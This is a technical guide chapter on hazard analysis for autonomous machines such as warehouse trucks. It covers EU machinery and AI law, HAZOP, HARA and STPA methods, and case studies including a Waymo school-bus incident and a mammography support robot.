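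The same section requires the machine's log to cover interventions and each version of the safety software for five years after that version is uploaded. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for a year. Investigators at Tempe and San Francisco depended on data of this kind. But the law requires the records only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when an authority gives reasons for asking, and this provision gives an injured worker no right to see them.

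Self-evolving machines must also, where relevant, communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. This could help with the truck that slows for a corner and seems to be giving way. But the law defines operators as people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, and that doesn't obviously include a picker walking past.

Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) confirms that a third party must do so for six categories in Part A of Annex I. Two of these concern machine learning: safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and systems of the same kind that a manufacturer builds into a machine without selling them separately.

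The third party is a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Its certificate may cover less than a buyer expects. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) advise that when a learned system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, not the complete machine. A truck with a certified person detector could still have a planner that passes very close to people, and no third party would have to assess that planner.

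### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The developers trained the trucks' person detector before delivery and then froze it, so it no longer changes in use. Whether it is "self-evolving" under the law is an open question, and the law's general list of definitions doesn't include the term. The answer has large consequences because most machine-learning models in use are also frozen after training, as Intertek (2025) points out.

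On the narrow reading, only systems that keep learning in service are self-evolving. This is the more natural meaning of the words. Part B refers to an intended evolution that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale, which makes little sense for a model that will never change. And if every system built with machine learning counted as self-evolving, the legislators would have needed only the phrase "using machine learning approaches".

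*Self evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the testing and certification company Intertek, argues for a broad reading in which a system with fixed parameters may still count as self-evolving if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading because it sells certification, and the description could also fit a good deal of ordinary software.

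A better argument for the broad reading comes from the law itself. A category of machine belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment. A person detector meets both conditions even after its learning is frozen, because it can still miss people in dark coats. The narrow reading would also leave the two machine-learning categories almost empty, since section 1.2.1 already forbids most of the changes a safety function could make to itself.

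Official guidance would carry more weight than a certifier's view or an outsider's reading of the text, but it does not yet settle whether frozen models belong in these categories. The notified bodies' sheets, which the European Commission's expert group on machinery has endorsed, cover only how to assess the categories. The Commission is also preparing a guide to the law. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running report by a firm that sells compliance software, the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the drafts on AI-based safety functions still lacked full approval from the guide's editors, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

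Even the finished guide won't be legally binding. According to the minutes published as the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials told the group that the guide would clarify the law through examples and good practice, and that binding interpretation was a matter for the Court of Justice.

The dispute may matter less for a detector that a supplier sells separately, because Part B of Annex I has its own entry for protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers of Part B products can avoid third-party assessment only by relying on harmonised standards. According to the minutes, the Commission told an industry group that third-party assessment is unavoidable if those standards aren't ready. At the same meeting, the standards bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that this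 might be because few machines use AI-based safety systems.

The dispute matters most for a manufacturer that develops its own detector and builds it into the truck, because the entry for protective devices probably doesn't cover a detector that isn't sold separately. The wording supports the narrow reading but the purpose supports the broad one, so such a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading without asking the authorities. If a court later adopted the broad reading, every truck already sold would lack a compulsory assessment.

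Technical guidance is limited too. ISO's technical report on machine learning in machinery covers only applications designed to act within specific limits, according to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *CEN ISO/TR 22100-5:2022* (2021). Its examples include automated guided vehicles working without perimeter safeguards, according to a summary by the retailer iTeh Standards, *CEN ISO/TR 22100-5:2022* (2022). The report is therefore relevant to the trucks as long as someone has written down their limits.

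### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Machines that use AI also come under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if the system is either a safety component or itself the regulated product, and if the machinery law also requires a third party to assess the product. The dispute about frozen models therefore affects this classification too. If the trucks' built-in detector needs no third-party assessment under the machinery law, it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act.

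The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, apply the term "safety component" to systems whose purpose is to prevent harm and also to systems whose failure would endanger people. The draft gives the example of software that makes a gas boiler more efficient, which counts if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. By the same logic, the trucks' route planner could be a safety component, although its purpose is to save time. The draft also treats false negatives and performance drift as possible malfunctions, so a detector that misses a kneeling worker could have malfunctioned in the legal sense even if an engineer finds no fault in it.

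Until July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply directly to machinery, on top of the machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving the machinery law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions still apply directly to AI in machinery, including the rule for classifying systems as high-risk but not the requirements for systems classified that way.

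The Omnibus requires the Commission to bring those requirements back through the machinery law by adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. The Commission must do this through *delegated acts*, which are rules it writes under powers from the legislators and which either the European Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

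The machinery law applies without these additions for about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts and toys, to the same day in August 2028, so the move to Section B did not create this gap by itself.

**The case for one set of rules.** The legislators made the move because they thought the two laws might overlap and that machinery was specific enough to need its own rules. Otherwise, a manufacturer would have had to assess the truck's risks and keep records under both laws. At the 2025 meeting, Ireland asked whether a manufacturer would need one notified body for the machine and another for its AI, and the Commission had no definite answer. The notified bodies later agreed that one could do both jobs. A single text should also help the analyst, who can trace each hazard to one list of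 requirements.

The Omnibus itself weakens the argument. Another of its recitals describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and refers to provisions that already let companies include AI risks in their existing risk assessments. If that is right, the overlap was mostly paperwork, and better guidance might have dealt with it.

Trade unions opposed the move, and the text gives workers some grounds for concern. The AI Act's requirements were already written, whereas the Commission has yet to write those promised for machinery, and the words "relevant" and "reflected" in the text leave it some discretion. The new requirements will also cover only health and safety, while the AI Act protects fundamental rights too. For example, a camera system that follows warehouse pickers can be safe and still intrude on their privacy.

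The most concrete loss is the duty in Article 26 of the AI Act that requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Article 26 no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. The machinery law is mainly addressed to those who make and sell machines, so a duty on employers would fit awkwardly there. The objection is weaker on technical safety, because the Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's, and the unions can hold the Commission to that when it consults on the draft.

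## Finding hazards by asking how each function can go wrong

Once the scope is written down, the analyst can take the machine's functions one at a time and ask how each could go wrong. HAZOP, the guideword study introduced earlier, is a common way to do this. Chemical engineers developed it for pipework, where a team would ask what happens if there is no flow, more flow or reverse flow. Software engineers later adapted it to flows of data. HAZOP produces an unranked list of dangerous deviations, so car engineers use a separate procedure to decide which matter most.

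### A HAZOP step by step

The team chooses a function, here "detect people in the path", and writes down its intention. For the warehouse trucks, this could be to report the position of every person within 6 metres of the truck and half a metre of its planned route, accurate to 20 centimetres, no more than 0.2 seconds after they come into view. The intention needs figures because a deviation is a departure from it, and the team can't identify departures from an intention as vague as "detect people reliably".

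The chair then reads out the guidewords. For each one, the team agrees what the deviation would be, what could cause it, what the truck would do as a result and which existing safeguard would prevent harm. If the safeguard is weak or missing, the team records an action and names someone to carry it out. The entries below are invented.

| Guideword | Deviation | Effect | Possible cause | Safeguard |
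|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a person kneeling at a rack | Truck does not slow down | Few kneeling people in the training pictures | Laser scanner, if part of the person crosses its plane |
| Less | Reports one person where there are two | Truck steers around one and towards the other | One person hides the other from the camera | Laser scanner |
| As well as | Reports a person who is not there | Truck stops hard and a raised load may fall | Life-size figure on a poster | None yet |
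| Other than | Classifies a crouching person as a box | Planner assumes the "box" will stay still and passes close | Person is holding a large carton | Same minimum gap for every object |
| More | Reports a person as further away than they are | Truck brakes late | Someone has knocked the camera out of line | Laser scanner measures the distance separately |
| Reverse | Reports an approaching person as walking away | Truck speeds up | Person is walking backwards, pulling a trolley | Planner ignores direction at close range |
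| Late | Reports a person half a second too late | Truck travels another metre at 2 m/s before braking | Crowded scene overloads the processor | Timer stops the truck if pictures queue up |
| Intermittent | Reports a person in some pictures only | Truck brakes and speeds up by turns | Person is walking behind rack uprights | Software remembers a lost person for two seconds |

An analyst who considered only failures to detect people would have overlooked the false alarm in the third row, for which the truck has no safeguard. The scanner is listed as a safeguard in three rows, so a dirty scanner window would weaken the protection in all three. The procedure doesn't require the team to look for such shared weaknesses, because it covers the table one row at a time.

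VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, warns that HAZOP's success depends on the expertise of the moderator and participants. It also advises against using HAZOP alone for a complex system.

### Guidewords for perception

The table's guidewords come from *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022), which adapted them for machines that perceive their surroundings. The paper focuses on the point where perception software passes its description of the scene to decision-making software, which has nothing else to check the description against. It calls a description that differs significantly from reality a *hazardous internal system state*.

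Molloy and McDermid dropped "before" and "after" from the standard list because they care about what the description contains, not the order in which the software found each item. They kept "reverse" for a value with the wrong sign, such as when the software reports that a person walking towards the truck is walking away. They added "intermittent" because real systems often find an object, lose it and find it again.

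An analyst can sort the adapted guidewords into four kinds of error:

- **Existence:** the software misses something or reports something that isn't there ("no", "less", "part of", "more", "as well as").
- **Class:** it gives an object the wrong label ("other than").
- **Position:** it gets a distance, speed or direction wrong ("reverse", or "more" and "less" when the team applies them to a measurement).
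- **Timing:** it reports an object too early, too late or on and off ("early", "late", "intermittent").

Sorting the errors this way helps because their remedies differ. A laser scanner can confirm that something is four metres ahead, but it can't reliably tell a crouching person from a box, so for errors of class, the designers may do better to make the planner depend less on the label. The categories aren't fully separate, since an object's label can also flicker. Molloy and McDermid accept that several of their guidewords overlap and that experience may allow a shorter list.

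Whether a deviation is dangerous depends on how the rest of the machine responds to it. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla whose software classified the moon as an amber traffic light, which could make the car slow down unexpectedly and cause a rear-end collision. Another Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, but they think this was unlikely to be hazardous because the false image would disappear as the car moved on.

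### A partial analysis of lane keeping

Molloy and McDermid tried their guidewords on an automated lane-keeping system, which steers a car and controls its speed within a lane. Their main tables cover lane centring by camera and cruise control by radar. The tables list 46 deviations in ten pieces of information, such as the lane markings and the distance to the car in front, each assessed on a motorway, on a main road and in town. The setting can change who gets hurt. If the camera software treats too much of the scene as drivable, the car may enter the hard shoulder on a motorway, a cycle lane on a main road or the pavement in town.

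Some rows lead directly to a calculation. A car's sideways acceleration in a bend is its speed squared divided by the bend's radius, and Molloy and McDermid cite a UN limit of 3 m/s² in normal operation. Suppose the camera software reports a 250-metre radius as 300 metres. At 30 m/s, the car would be exactly at the limit if the reported radius were correct, but its actual sideways acceleration would be 3.6 m/s².

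Even an absurd deviation can be useful. Applying "reverse" to the distance ahead puts the other car behind the radar, which only faces forwards. That reading is impossible, so the software should detect and reject it. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

The analysis treats each type of sensor separately and leaves out failures that several functions share. Many of the listed causes, such as "incorrect interpretation of camera data", add little to the description of the deviation. Explaining why a learned model misinterprets an image requires other methods, described later. One appendix table also seems to have two effects swapped. It predicts that emergency braking will come too early if the radar overestimates the distance to the car in front, but that error would make the system brake too late. Mistakes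 like this are easy to make in long, repetitive tables, so a second person should check them.

Molloy and McDermid expect the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway, and reply that such malfunctions do reach cars in use. That is good evidence that designers miss problems, but it doesn't show that a HAZOP would have found them. They also don't test whether another team would produce a similar list.

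### A proposal from Britain's safety regulator

In a 2025 proposal, Chambers, of the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adapts HAZOP and three related methods to industrial AI. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, funded the proposal, but it is not HSE policy, and its disclaimer attributes the opinions to Chambers alone.

Chambers adds guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". His five-row worksheet for the driverless factory vehicle also uses "bias amplification" and "generalisation failure". Under "overconfidence", for example, the vehicle attempts a risky manoeuvre because its planning software overestimates how likely it is that the way is clear. Chambers recommends making the software account for its own uncertainty.

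Chambers's guidewords, such as "drift" and "bias amplification", already identify a cause, whereas a team using the classical guideword "late" has to think of reasons for the delay. Having a list of known problems to ask about helps engineers who have never trained a model, but it also steers them towards problems that someone has already named. A team could reasonably use the classical guidewords first and Chambers's afterwards as a checklist.

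Chambers also adapts FMEA by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Misreading the surroundings gets the highest total, at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. A deliberate attack on the sensors has the highest severity score, 10, but the lowest total, 160, because he rates it as rare. He gives no data for the scores, so they illustrate the procedure but are little evidence of the actual risks.

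Another worksheet uses *layer of protection analysis*, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. Chambers assumes that drift causes a navigation error once in ten years, that three safeguards each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and that a fourth has a 1 in 100 chance. A collision would then happen once in a million years, which meets his target of at most once in 100,000 years.

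The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers notes that the first safeguard, anomaly-detection software, could fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. Two others, a remote override and an emergency stop button, need a person to act. If the anomaly software fails with the AI and nobody is watching, only the separate laser-based system remains, and the estimate becomes one collision in 1,000 years, a hundred times the target rate.

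### Ranking hazards with HARA

Car engineers rank hazards with *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), a procedure from ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. They combine each malfunction with a situation and rate the pair on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) measures how badly people could be hurt. Exposure (E0 to E4) measures how often the vehicle is in that situation. Controllability (C0 to C3) measures how hard it would be for the driver or others involved to avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest.

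The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety requirements are. Under the rule in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the analyst adds the three ratings. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Engineers then write a safety goal for every pair above QM, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains.

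The scheme is meant for road vehicles, but a forklift can illustrate it. Suppose a forklift with a human driver has a system that brakes for people, and the system fails as a picker crosses a busy aisle. The forklift could kill her, so the severity is S3. People are in the aisles for most of the shift, so the exposure is E4. An attentive driver would usually brake in time, which suggests a controllability of C2. The total is 9, or ASIL C.

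HARA deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't naturally cover a detector that misses a kneeling worker without malfunctioning. The separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality covers such cases, but VDA points out that the standard offers no systematic way to prioritise them.

### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm through timely reactions, and those people can include passengers and people near the vehicle as well as the driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes it more narrowly as an average driver's ability to avoid the harm, which can't be assessed for a driverless truck. The cautious answer is to assume that nobody can prevent the harm, and according to the same paper, controllability can generally be expected to rise to C3 once a car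 no longer needs constant supervision. The picker's case then totals 10 and becomes ASIL D. This is simple, but a truck in an open hall, where people can step aside, gets the same controllability rating as one in a narrow aisle, where they can't.

Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published a full HARA, which companies rarely do, in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. Their vehicle follows road crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. They argue that controllability depends on the surrounding road users because nobody is on board. They rated the detection of obstacles, including people, only QM because the people involved can generally control the situation at such a low speed.

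The warehouse trucks are slower still, at 2 m/s or about 7 km/h. The same reasoning would rate their person detection QM too, but that would be hard to defend for a picker kneeling between two racks with her back to the truck. Her case could therefore be rated QM, C or D, depending on whose reactions the analyst counts. Stolte and colleagues say that their severity and controllability ratings are based purely on expert judgement.

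**Including the machine in controllability.** Some analysts extend the definition of controllability to the machine itself. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), for example, defines it as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent or mitigate the hazard. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, show how this can go wrong. They analyse driverless delivery vans that follow instructions from a depot's sensors and computers, and find eight hazards by applying four guidewords to the functions. They then rate the resulting safety goals at different speeds, with and without limits on where people can walk. The goal for the depot's sensors rises from QM at low speed with restricted access to ASIL C at high speed with people walking freely.

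In the most dangerous case, Pandey and colleagues rate the van's obstacle detection and brakes only ASIL B, because automatic emergency braking provides some control. But the emergency braking needs working brakes and a signal from the obstacle detection. If either system fails, the van loses the backup that justified the lower rating.

The published ratings also omit slow vans among people who walk freely, the case closest to the warehouse. The van must stop if it loses contact with the depot for more than three seconds. This limit was calculated to match the 10-metre range of the van's sensors, but at 15 mph the van travels about 20 metres in that time.

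*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to use in place of the driver's reactions. *Transferability*, from T0 (best) to T3, describes how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup and reach a safe state in time. *Predictability*, from P0 (best) to P3, describes how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. To combine them, the analyst takes the transferability number and adds 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2, or 2 for P3, capping the total at 3.

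Suppose the forklift's backup usually works (T1), but people often misread the forklift when it slows for a corner (P2). The combined controllability is 1 + 1 = 2, or C2. The scheme also compares what designers claim with what tests support. If the designers claim T1 because the forklift can pull into a side bay, but the bays are often full and it has to stop in the aisle, the evidence supports only T2. The designers then have to qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the forklift operates.

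Shinde and colleagues warn against counting a backup twice, once to lower the controllability rating and again as the safeguard that meets the resulting requirement. Under their rule, an excellent backup on a predictable vehicle gives C0. If that became the official rating, no ASIL would apply, which would remove the requirement to build the backup carefully. They therefore present the combined number as supporting evidence, not as a replacement for the official rating. The scheme is a research proposal and is not part of ISO 26262.

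For the warehouse trucks, the safest course is to assume C3 wherever a person might not see the truck or might not be able to get away. The scanner can then be counted once, as a safeguard, and the scanner's designers have to show that it works.

### Too many situations

Whether a deviation is hazardous depends on the situation, and autonomous machines encounter many different situations. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins reports that this is the main reason brainstorming, checklists and other techniques suggested by ISO 26262 have not proved particularly effective for autonomous driving. He cites a US government study that applied 7 guidewords to 24 functions of a lane-centring system and found 113 hazardous malfunctions.

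Suppose the forklift team applies 10 guidewords to 12 functions, which gives 120 questions. With 5 places, 3 levels of lighting, 2 floor conditions and 8 groups of people, there are 240 situations, so asking every question in each situation makes 28,800 questions. At two minutes each, the team would need 24 working weeks of 40 hours.

Analysts have to cut this down. Molloy and McDermid suggest skipping guidewords that only repeat earlier answers, and building shared hazard lists for standard functions, as aircraft engineers do. Stolte and colleagues restricted what the machine could do, dropping a plan to let it drive around obstacles because the project lacked the resources. Software can generate the situations, but Stolte and colleagues point out that people must still assess each one. Grouping situations is quicker, but analysts can then overlook the mechanic on his trolley in a group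 such as "pedestrians".

### Decisions that match the intention

Guidewords are easier to apply to measurements than to choices. "Less" has an obvious meaning for a distance, but its meaning is unclear for a decision to wait or to pass. Hawkins describes a separate set of guidewords for planning, which includes "conflicting" and "physically not possible". Using "conflicting", the forklift team might identify a case where the fleet manager orders a truck to clear a fire exit while the truck's planner holds it still for a person.

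A HAZOP team looks for departures from the intention, so even with better guidewords it can miss an intention that is itself dangerous. The San Francisco robotaxi pulled over after a collision that its software had registered as a side impact. A team studying the function "pull over after a collision" would have listed "no" and "late" as deviations, but the woman under the car needed it not to pull over. In STPA, the subject of the next section, analysts ask when a command would be unsafe even if the machine carried it out perfectly.

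### Hazards that need two functions to combine

In Tempe, Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarded her previous positions each time. The changing labels and the lost positions would each have mattered less without the other, so a team that examined each function alone could have marked both deviations as tolerable. VDA says that HAZOP detects risks from interacting components only to a limited extent, and suggests adding fault trees or event trees.

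The same thing can happen with the forklift's stopping distance. On a dry floor at 2 m/s, the truck needs 2 metres to stop, half a metre less than the scanner's stopping zone. If the scanner reports a person 0.2 seconds late, the truck needs 2.4 metres and still stops in time. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² to protect a raised load, it needs about 2.3 metres and also stops in time. If both happen, it needs about 2.7 metres and hits the person at roughly 0.8 m/s.

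The order of events can matter too. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that neither HARA nor STPA adequately describes how one hazardous state leads to another. They add a model of the vehicle's states and the events that move it between them. For example, if an evasive manoeuvre runs out of time, the vehicle tries to limit the damage instead.

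Checking every combination is rarely practical, since 120 deviations form 7,140 pairs even before considering the situations. A team can start with deviations that use up the same margin. For the forklift, it would list the deviations that delay detection, raise the speed or weaken the brakes, then add up their effects to find the combinations that use more than the spare half metre.

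## Finding hazards in control and interaction with STPA

In STPA, analysts start with the commands that people and machines give each other and identify the situations in which each command would be dangerous. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the method from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control. Control can fail because a part breaks, but it can also fail when every part works, because one part gives another a command that doesn't suit the situation.

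Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their step-by-step handbook on the method, give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft had to brake with its engines until it touched the ground and then shut them off at once. Sensors on its legs detected the landing, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software mistook the signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although nothing on the spacecraft had broken.

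Missing feedback can mislead people in a similar way. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survive in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Better software would give the pilots the missing cue, whereas stronger pedals would only withstand the excess braking.

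An STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions and explains how each could occur. The warehouse truck's "resume travel" command, which sets the truck moving again after a stop, illustrates these steps. The details are again invented.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury (L1) or damage to goods or the building (L2). The analyst lists hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system, separately from losses, because designers can control the system but not everything around it. They can't rule out a fire, but they can keep trucks away from the exits. Three hazards are enough for this example:

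- **H1:** A truck moves while someone is within half a metre of it or its load.
- **H2:** A truck or its load becomes unstable.
- **H3:** A truck blocks an escape route.

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is a cause, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook other reasons why a truck could hit someone. "A truck is moving" doesn't belong on the list either, because the warehouse can't work without moving trucks, even though they are a source of harm. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing at most seven to ten hazards at this stage. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. For example, H3 becomes "trucks must not block an escape route".

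### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of the system's controllers and what each one controls, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the warehouse, the fleet manager sends jobs and routes to each truck's planner and receives the truck's position. The remote operator can send "reroute" or "resume travel" and receives pictures and status messages. The planner commands the motors and brakes and receives feedback from the scanner, the camera's person detector and the wheel sensors. The scanner can also cut the drive directly.

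Every controller, whether a person or a program, has rules for choosing commands and a *process model*, which is its current picture of the situation. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of the process model beliefs, even when the controller is software. The planner "believes" that the aisle is clear when its stored description of the scene contains no people.

Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a problem. In this one, both the planner and the operator can order a truck to resume travel, but neither receives feedback about the other's orders.

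### Four ways for "resume travel" to be unsafe

A controller can act unsafely in four ways: by withholding a command, giving one that is unsafe, giving one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applying one for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas claim that these four types are provably complete. They count a command with the wrong amount or direction as the second type. Even if they are right, an analyst can still miss a dangerous situation within a type.

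Each entry has to name the situation that makes the command dangerous, since "resume travel" is harmless most of the time. In the table, the command is a continuous permission, so the truck may move only while the planner keeps sending it. The constraints loosely follow the sentence patterns that *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) provides for each type.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Safety constraint |
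|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Planner does not give "resume travel" when the truck stands in front of a fire exit, the alarm is sounding and the way ahead is clear | H3 | Planner must give the command in this situation |
| Given | Planner gives it while a picker crouches beside the truck to pull torn wrapping out of a wheel | H1 | Planner must not give it while anyone is within half a metre |
| Wrong time or order | Planner gives it before the forks have come down to travel height | H2 | Planner must wait until the forks are down |
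| Wrong duration | Planner keeps giving it after someone has stepped into the truck's path | H1 | Planner must withdraw it within half a second of the person's appearing |

If "resume travel" were a single message with no duration, the last row would be empty. The analyst would then find the same danger by asking when the "stop" command could come too late.

The constraints for the fire exit and the crouching picker still leave one case unresolved. If people are already crowding around the truck when the alarm sounds, the planner must not move it, so the truck keeps blocking the exit. No rule about "resume travel" can solve this, so the designers have to forbid trucks from stopping in front of exits.

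### Why the command would go wrong

In the last step, the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a machine would not carry out a safe one properly.

The camera detected the picker as she walked up to the truck, but no sensor covers the spot beside the wheel where she is crouching. As in the HAZOP, the software keeps a record of a person for two seconds after losing detection, but she needs ten seconds to free the wrapping. After two seconds the planner's description of the scene contains nobody, and the planner issues "resume travel". The detector, the memory and the planner have all met their specifications. The designers could require the truck to stay still until a sensor has checked the place where the camera last detected her.

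Now suppose the planner correctly keeps the truck still, but the remote operator sees a clear picture and sends "resume travel" just before the picker arrives. The command is safe when she sends it, but the connection drops and the network delivers it 40 seconds late. A command that expires after one second would prevent this.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write out loss scenarios in full rather than list single causes like "network delay". A bare list hides how several causes combine and reduces the analysis to something like an FMEA.

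### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi encountered a school bus picking up students in Austin, Texas. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped on an undivided road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped.

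The robotaxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash. A month earlier, Waymo had notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after similar incidents.

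Any STPA of this event has the benefit of hindsight, because someone who knows that the agent answered "No" will naturally look at that answer first. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) assigns past accidents to a related method, CAST, and uses STPA to look for inadequate control in a design. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The moving car is at the bottom of the control loop. The driving software commands the car's motors and brakes and receives feedback from its sensors. The remote agent is beside or above the software, and receives a question and returns an answer. The NTSB doesn't describe what pictures the agent had. Waymo is above both, because it writes the software, instructs the agents and decides where and when the cars run. Its feedback comes from its own records and from the school district's complaints.

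In the unsafe control action, the driving software resumes travel while a school bus is loading students with its stop arms extended. The software apparently did this because it wrongly treated the bus as having no active signals. The car had stopped correctly, so the software presumably had some evidence of a school bus, but it seems to have given the agent's answer more weight.

The reason the agent answered "No" is unknown. The picture may have been poor or out of date, or the agent may have seen other traffic pass and assumed the bus was about to leave. The question may also have been one of many that morning. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes the passing traffic as the reason the car asked, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

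An analyst can derive safeguards without knowing which explanation is right. Because a wrong "no" could kill a child and a wrong "yes" only delays the car by a few minutes, the software shouldn't treat the two answers alike. It could accept a "yes" without checking it, but after a "no" keep the car stopped until the car's own cameras show that the stop arms have folded in. The agent should have a live view of the arms and a third option, "can't tell", which also keeps the car stopped. Asking a second agent would help less if both saw the same blurred picture.

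The drawback of these safeguards is that a car that waits for certainty may block the road behind a broken-down bus. The safeguards are fairly obvious once someone has written down "agent reports no active signals while the signals are active". An analyst who went through the four types for the agent's answer before launch would probably have written that line. But it would have been one of many, and STPA does not guarantee that Waymo would have acted on it.

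STPA also applies to managers' commands. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours and that Waymo refused. He asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operation when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. In STPA's terms, Waymo withheld the command "suspend operation", and an analyst would have asked beforehand how many illegal passes should trigger it. The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how such companies use remote assistance.

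The robotaxi was one of six vehicles that passed the bus, so the event is weak evidence that robotaxis treat school buses worse than other traffic does. The other vehicles' behavior doesn't excuse the robotaxi, because students crossing the road need every vehicle to stay stopped. STPA's worst-case environment would also include drivers who ignore the stop arms. While the robotaxi was stopped, it blocked its lane, and the car behind it passed the bus only after the robotaxi had moved off.

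### A robot that has to hold the patient

MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype at the University of York, supports patients with reduced upper-body strength in the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't hold these patients without being exposed to radiation themselves. The robot has to hold people, whereas many machines that work near them are designed to avoid contact or to stop when it occurs. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard analysis of MammoBot carried out while its design was still at an early stage.

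They first mapped the procedure with radiographers, engineers and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association. The map has eight main steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient, with decision points between them. They then analysed every step and decision with SHARD, a method related to HAZOP for computer-based systems. Its five guidewords are "omission", "commission" (doing something when it isn't wanted), "early", "late" and "value". Finally, they applied STPA only to the actions of the radiographer and the patient, leaving technical faults to SHARD.

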